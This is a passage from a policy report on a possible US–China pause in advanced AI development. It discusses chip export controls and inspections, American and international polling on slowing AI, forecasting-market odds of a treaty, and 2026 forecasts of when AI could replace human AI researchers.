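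A negotiator could combine the two rules, for example by setting the ceiling somewhat above the American level and letting both sides approach it slowly. But appealing to safety can't settle the argument over who gains, because the two rules might make AI equally safe while putting different countries ahead. The dispute would matter much less if both governments came to believe that the next few steps could be fatal to whoever took them.

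### Whether chip controls help or hinder a pause

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department announced further restrictions, including limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad.

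The controls are useful for a pause by the United States alone. If a chip shortage slowed the Chinese company in the earlier example by a quarter, it would need 16 months to catch up instead of 12, so the Americans could pause for four months longer without losing first place. A shortage would also leave fewer chips in China for a secret project to use.

Experts and officials disagree about how much the controls slow Chinese developers. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. But the Associated Press reported in September that Chinese models are, by some measures, about as capable as American ones. Part of the explanation may be distillation, which depends more on access to a strong model than on a huge stock of chips. If so, an American pause would slow China somewhat even without chip controls, because Chinese developers would have no newer American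 models to distill.

The export controls look less helpful for a joint pause. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summarized the Chinese view as a question about what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. A government that thinks its rival wants to hold it back will see any proposed limit as another attempt to do so. In a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, that suspicion can be enough to keep both racing.

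The controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Bessent noted that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. Inspectors could trace imported chips through Nvidia's sales records, but China would hold the records of chips made there for Chinese data centres.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions reward countries for joining, but the American chip controls apply to China however it behaves on AI safety, so they give it no reason to accept limits. The United States could change this by offering more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that used them. That would be risky, since China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, and nothing Bessent said after Shenzhen suggested that Washington was considering it.

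So far the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport two days after the new restrictions, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But China gives up very little by agreeing to talk and to report accidents. A verified pause would require Beijing to let American inspectors count the chips that Washington has spent four years trying to keep out of China.

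## What surveys and forecasts say about support and likelihood

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, but most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults late that month. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said it was too fast.

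Other polls give similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts the share at 63% in February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. But a September poll covered by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, found that only half of voters said so. These results don't show support for a pause, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from a few new rules to a worldwide ban.

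### How the wording changes the answer

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause when pollsters ask about it directly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, who were told that some experts had proposed temporarily pausing work on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until governments had stronger regulations. Of those surveyed, 67% supported the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure. The question didn't mention China, the benefits that a pause would delay, or any experts who opposed the idea.

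That autumn the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults. It reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of people supported both a pause and slow development. Many of them were probably expressing general caution rather than choosing a policy.

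Some pollsters combine pausing and slowing in one question. In Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 72% of 1,000 adults supported "pausing or slowing" AI so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. The report calls this support for a pause, but some of the 72% may have wanted only a slowdown. A month later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

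The best evidence on how wording affects support comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Temporary ban | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
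| Ban or no regulation | 63% | Not offered | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or standards | 21% | 66% | Not offered | 13% |
| Standards or no regulation | Not offered | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Far more respondents chose the ban than no regulation, but far more chose standards than the ban. Many people who support a pause in other polls might also prefer standards if given the option.

Yet in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This is also a conditional ban, but it has almost four times as much support as the one at 21% in the table. Respondents weren't offered an alternative to it, however, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. It would also let companies build models somewhat stronger than today's.

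The institute drew its sample from volunteers in online panels, so its exact percentages are less reliable than AP-NORC's, which come from a randomly recruited panel. But its results differ too much from question to question for the sampling method to explain.

### When the question mentions China

Most voters still prefer caution when a pollster mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But mentioning China does change some minds. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, though half still wanted limits.

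In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This is only weak evidence that Americans would pause while China continued, because stricter rules would probably reduce the US lead less than a pause would.

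Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports. In Just Capital's survey, 40% said losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused, a higher share than for any of the other four drawbacks listed. Opponents of an actual pause would talk about China constantly, so support would probably be lower than in polls that don't mention China. A pause that China joined would be easier to defend.

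### Other countries and AI researchers

People in many other countries are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In most of the more than 30 countries surveyed, majorities think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Southeast Asians are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are less so. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

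But people who like AI don't necessarily oppose a pause. In Just Capital's American survey, 78% of those who used AI every day supported pausing or slowing it, compared with 72% of all respondents. So we can't tell from the Ipsos figure what Chinese people think of a pause, and their government doesn't need their votes anyway.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind rivals can't explain why so few chose a slower rate. But they answered before AI agents did much research. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that some opinions have changed since, though people who choose to sign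 a statement aren't a representative sample.

### Whether support is strong enough to matter

Supporting a pause in a survey costs nothing. Many of Barrett and Dannenberg's students broke their pledges with only a few euros at stake.

Politicians care less about how many people agree with a policy than about how many would change their vote over it. Verasight found 67% for a pause and 16% against. If 3% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents would switch their vote, a candidate who backed a pause would gain 2.0% of the electorate and lose 2.4%. Opponents might care more because their jobs or savings depend on AI. Verasight's results suggest that supporters care more, with 36% strongly in favour and 5% strongly against, but people who say they feel strongly may still not change their vote.

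Voters say that AI matters to them. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a poll in which 76% preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks are so large. Questions like these don't show whether AI ranks above prices or health care, which a candidate needs to know. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June.

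Just before the November 2026 elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Even so, the issue probably didn't shift many votes between parties nationally. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

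*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres featured prominently in some major races. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. It also noted local concerns about energy costs, and many of these voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than superintelligence. The Democrats' victory is therefore poor evidence that voters want a pause. Whatever its motive, local opposition could still slow AI by limiting computing power.

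A vote in Congress may be a better test of support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it in a survey by the polling firm Data for Progress. A vote on the bill would show how much of that support members of Congress thought they could count on.

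### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has a question on whether the United States and China will both be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025, the estimated probability in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) was 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By August, the 2030 estimate had fallen to 16%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

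These estimates include treaties that would only monitor AI, so they imply an even lower chance of a treaty that imposed a pause. But countries can pause without a treaty, as the nuclear powers did with weapons tests in 1958.

Small differences between questions can change the forecasts a lot. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether both countries will have *signed* such a treaty. In January 2025, forecasters put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 35%, far higher than the forecast for the other question at any point in these months. Part of the gap exists because countries sometimes sign treaties that they never ratify. Another likely reason is that only 19 people had made a forecast.

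Forecasters also considered a pause by a single company. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), Metaculus asked whether, before 2026, at least one of the three would announce a pause of any length, for safety reasons, on all training runs above a certain size. In mid-2025 the 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. On the play-money market Manifold, the probability for a copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12%.

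No company announced such a pause by the deadline, but that doesn't show which estimate was better. Even if the true chance had been 12%, there would have been an 88% chance of no pause. Forecasters build a record by making many similar predictions, and there are few AI pauses to forecast.

Less than 11 months after the deadline, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run for safety reasons. If the question had run to the end of 2026, the judges would have had to decide whether delaying one model counted as pausing all large runs, and they could reasonably have decided that it did. The forecasters were right about 2025, but their 2.5% forecast did not mean that such a step was almost unthinkable.

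The chance that a pause will happen also differs from the chance that it would happen if leaders tried. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Washington and Beijing will seriously attempt a pause, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would succeed. The right forecast is then 10%, but a president deciding whether to try should use the 50%. A president who mistakes the 10% for the chance of success and gives up helps make the low forecast come true.

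### How soon a pause might be needed

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think AI will probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They define replacement as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

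Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. They use this estimate to calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup, then use several methods to work out what follows.

| Method | When AI replaces human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
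| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods don't allow for AI speeding up its own development further, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The group's record is also a reason for doubt, because less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup it now believes has happened. The forecasters also want a pause, and wrote that this made one "incredibly urgent".

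Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast is May 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues' analysis of California's SB 27. The medians of the others in the group fall later that year. If these forecasts are roughly right, governments have very little time. Even if California passes the bill in time, its limits would begin only weeks before Kokotajlo's date.

An international treaty would probably take much longer. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty a 16% chance, which comes to about 4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2030. At that rate, the chance of a treaty is roughly 2% between now and the end of May 2027, and 4% by the end of that year. Those odds are out of date, since forecasters gave them before the companies called for a slowdown and before Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. But even much better odds would leave a treaty in 2027 unlikely. The nuclear powers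 took almost five years to go from their promise to a treaty. A pause early enough for Kokotajlo's date would almost certainly have to begin with a promise too, before anyone had agreed on inspections.
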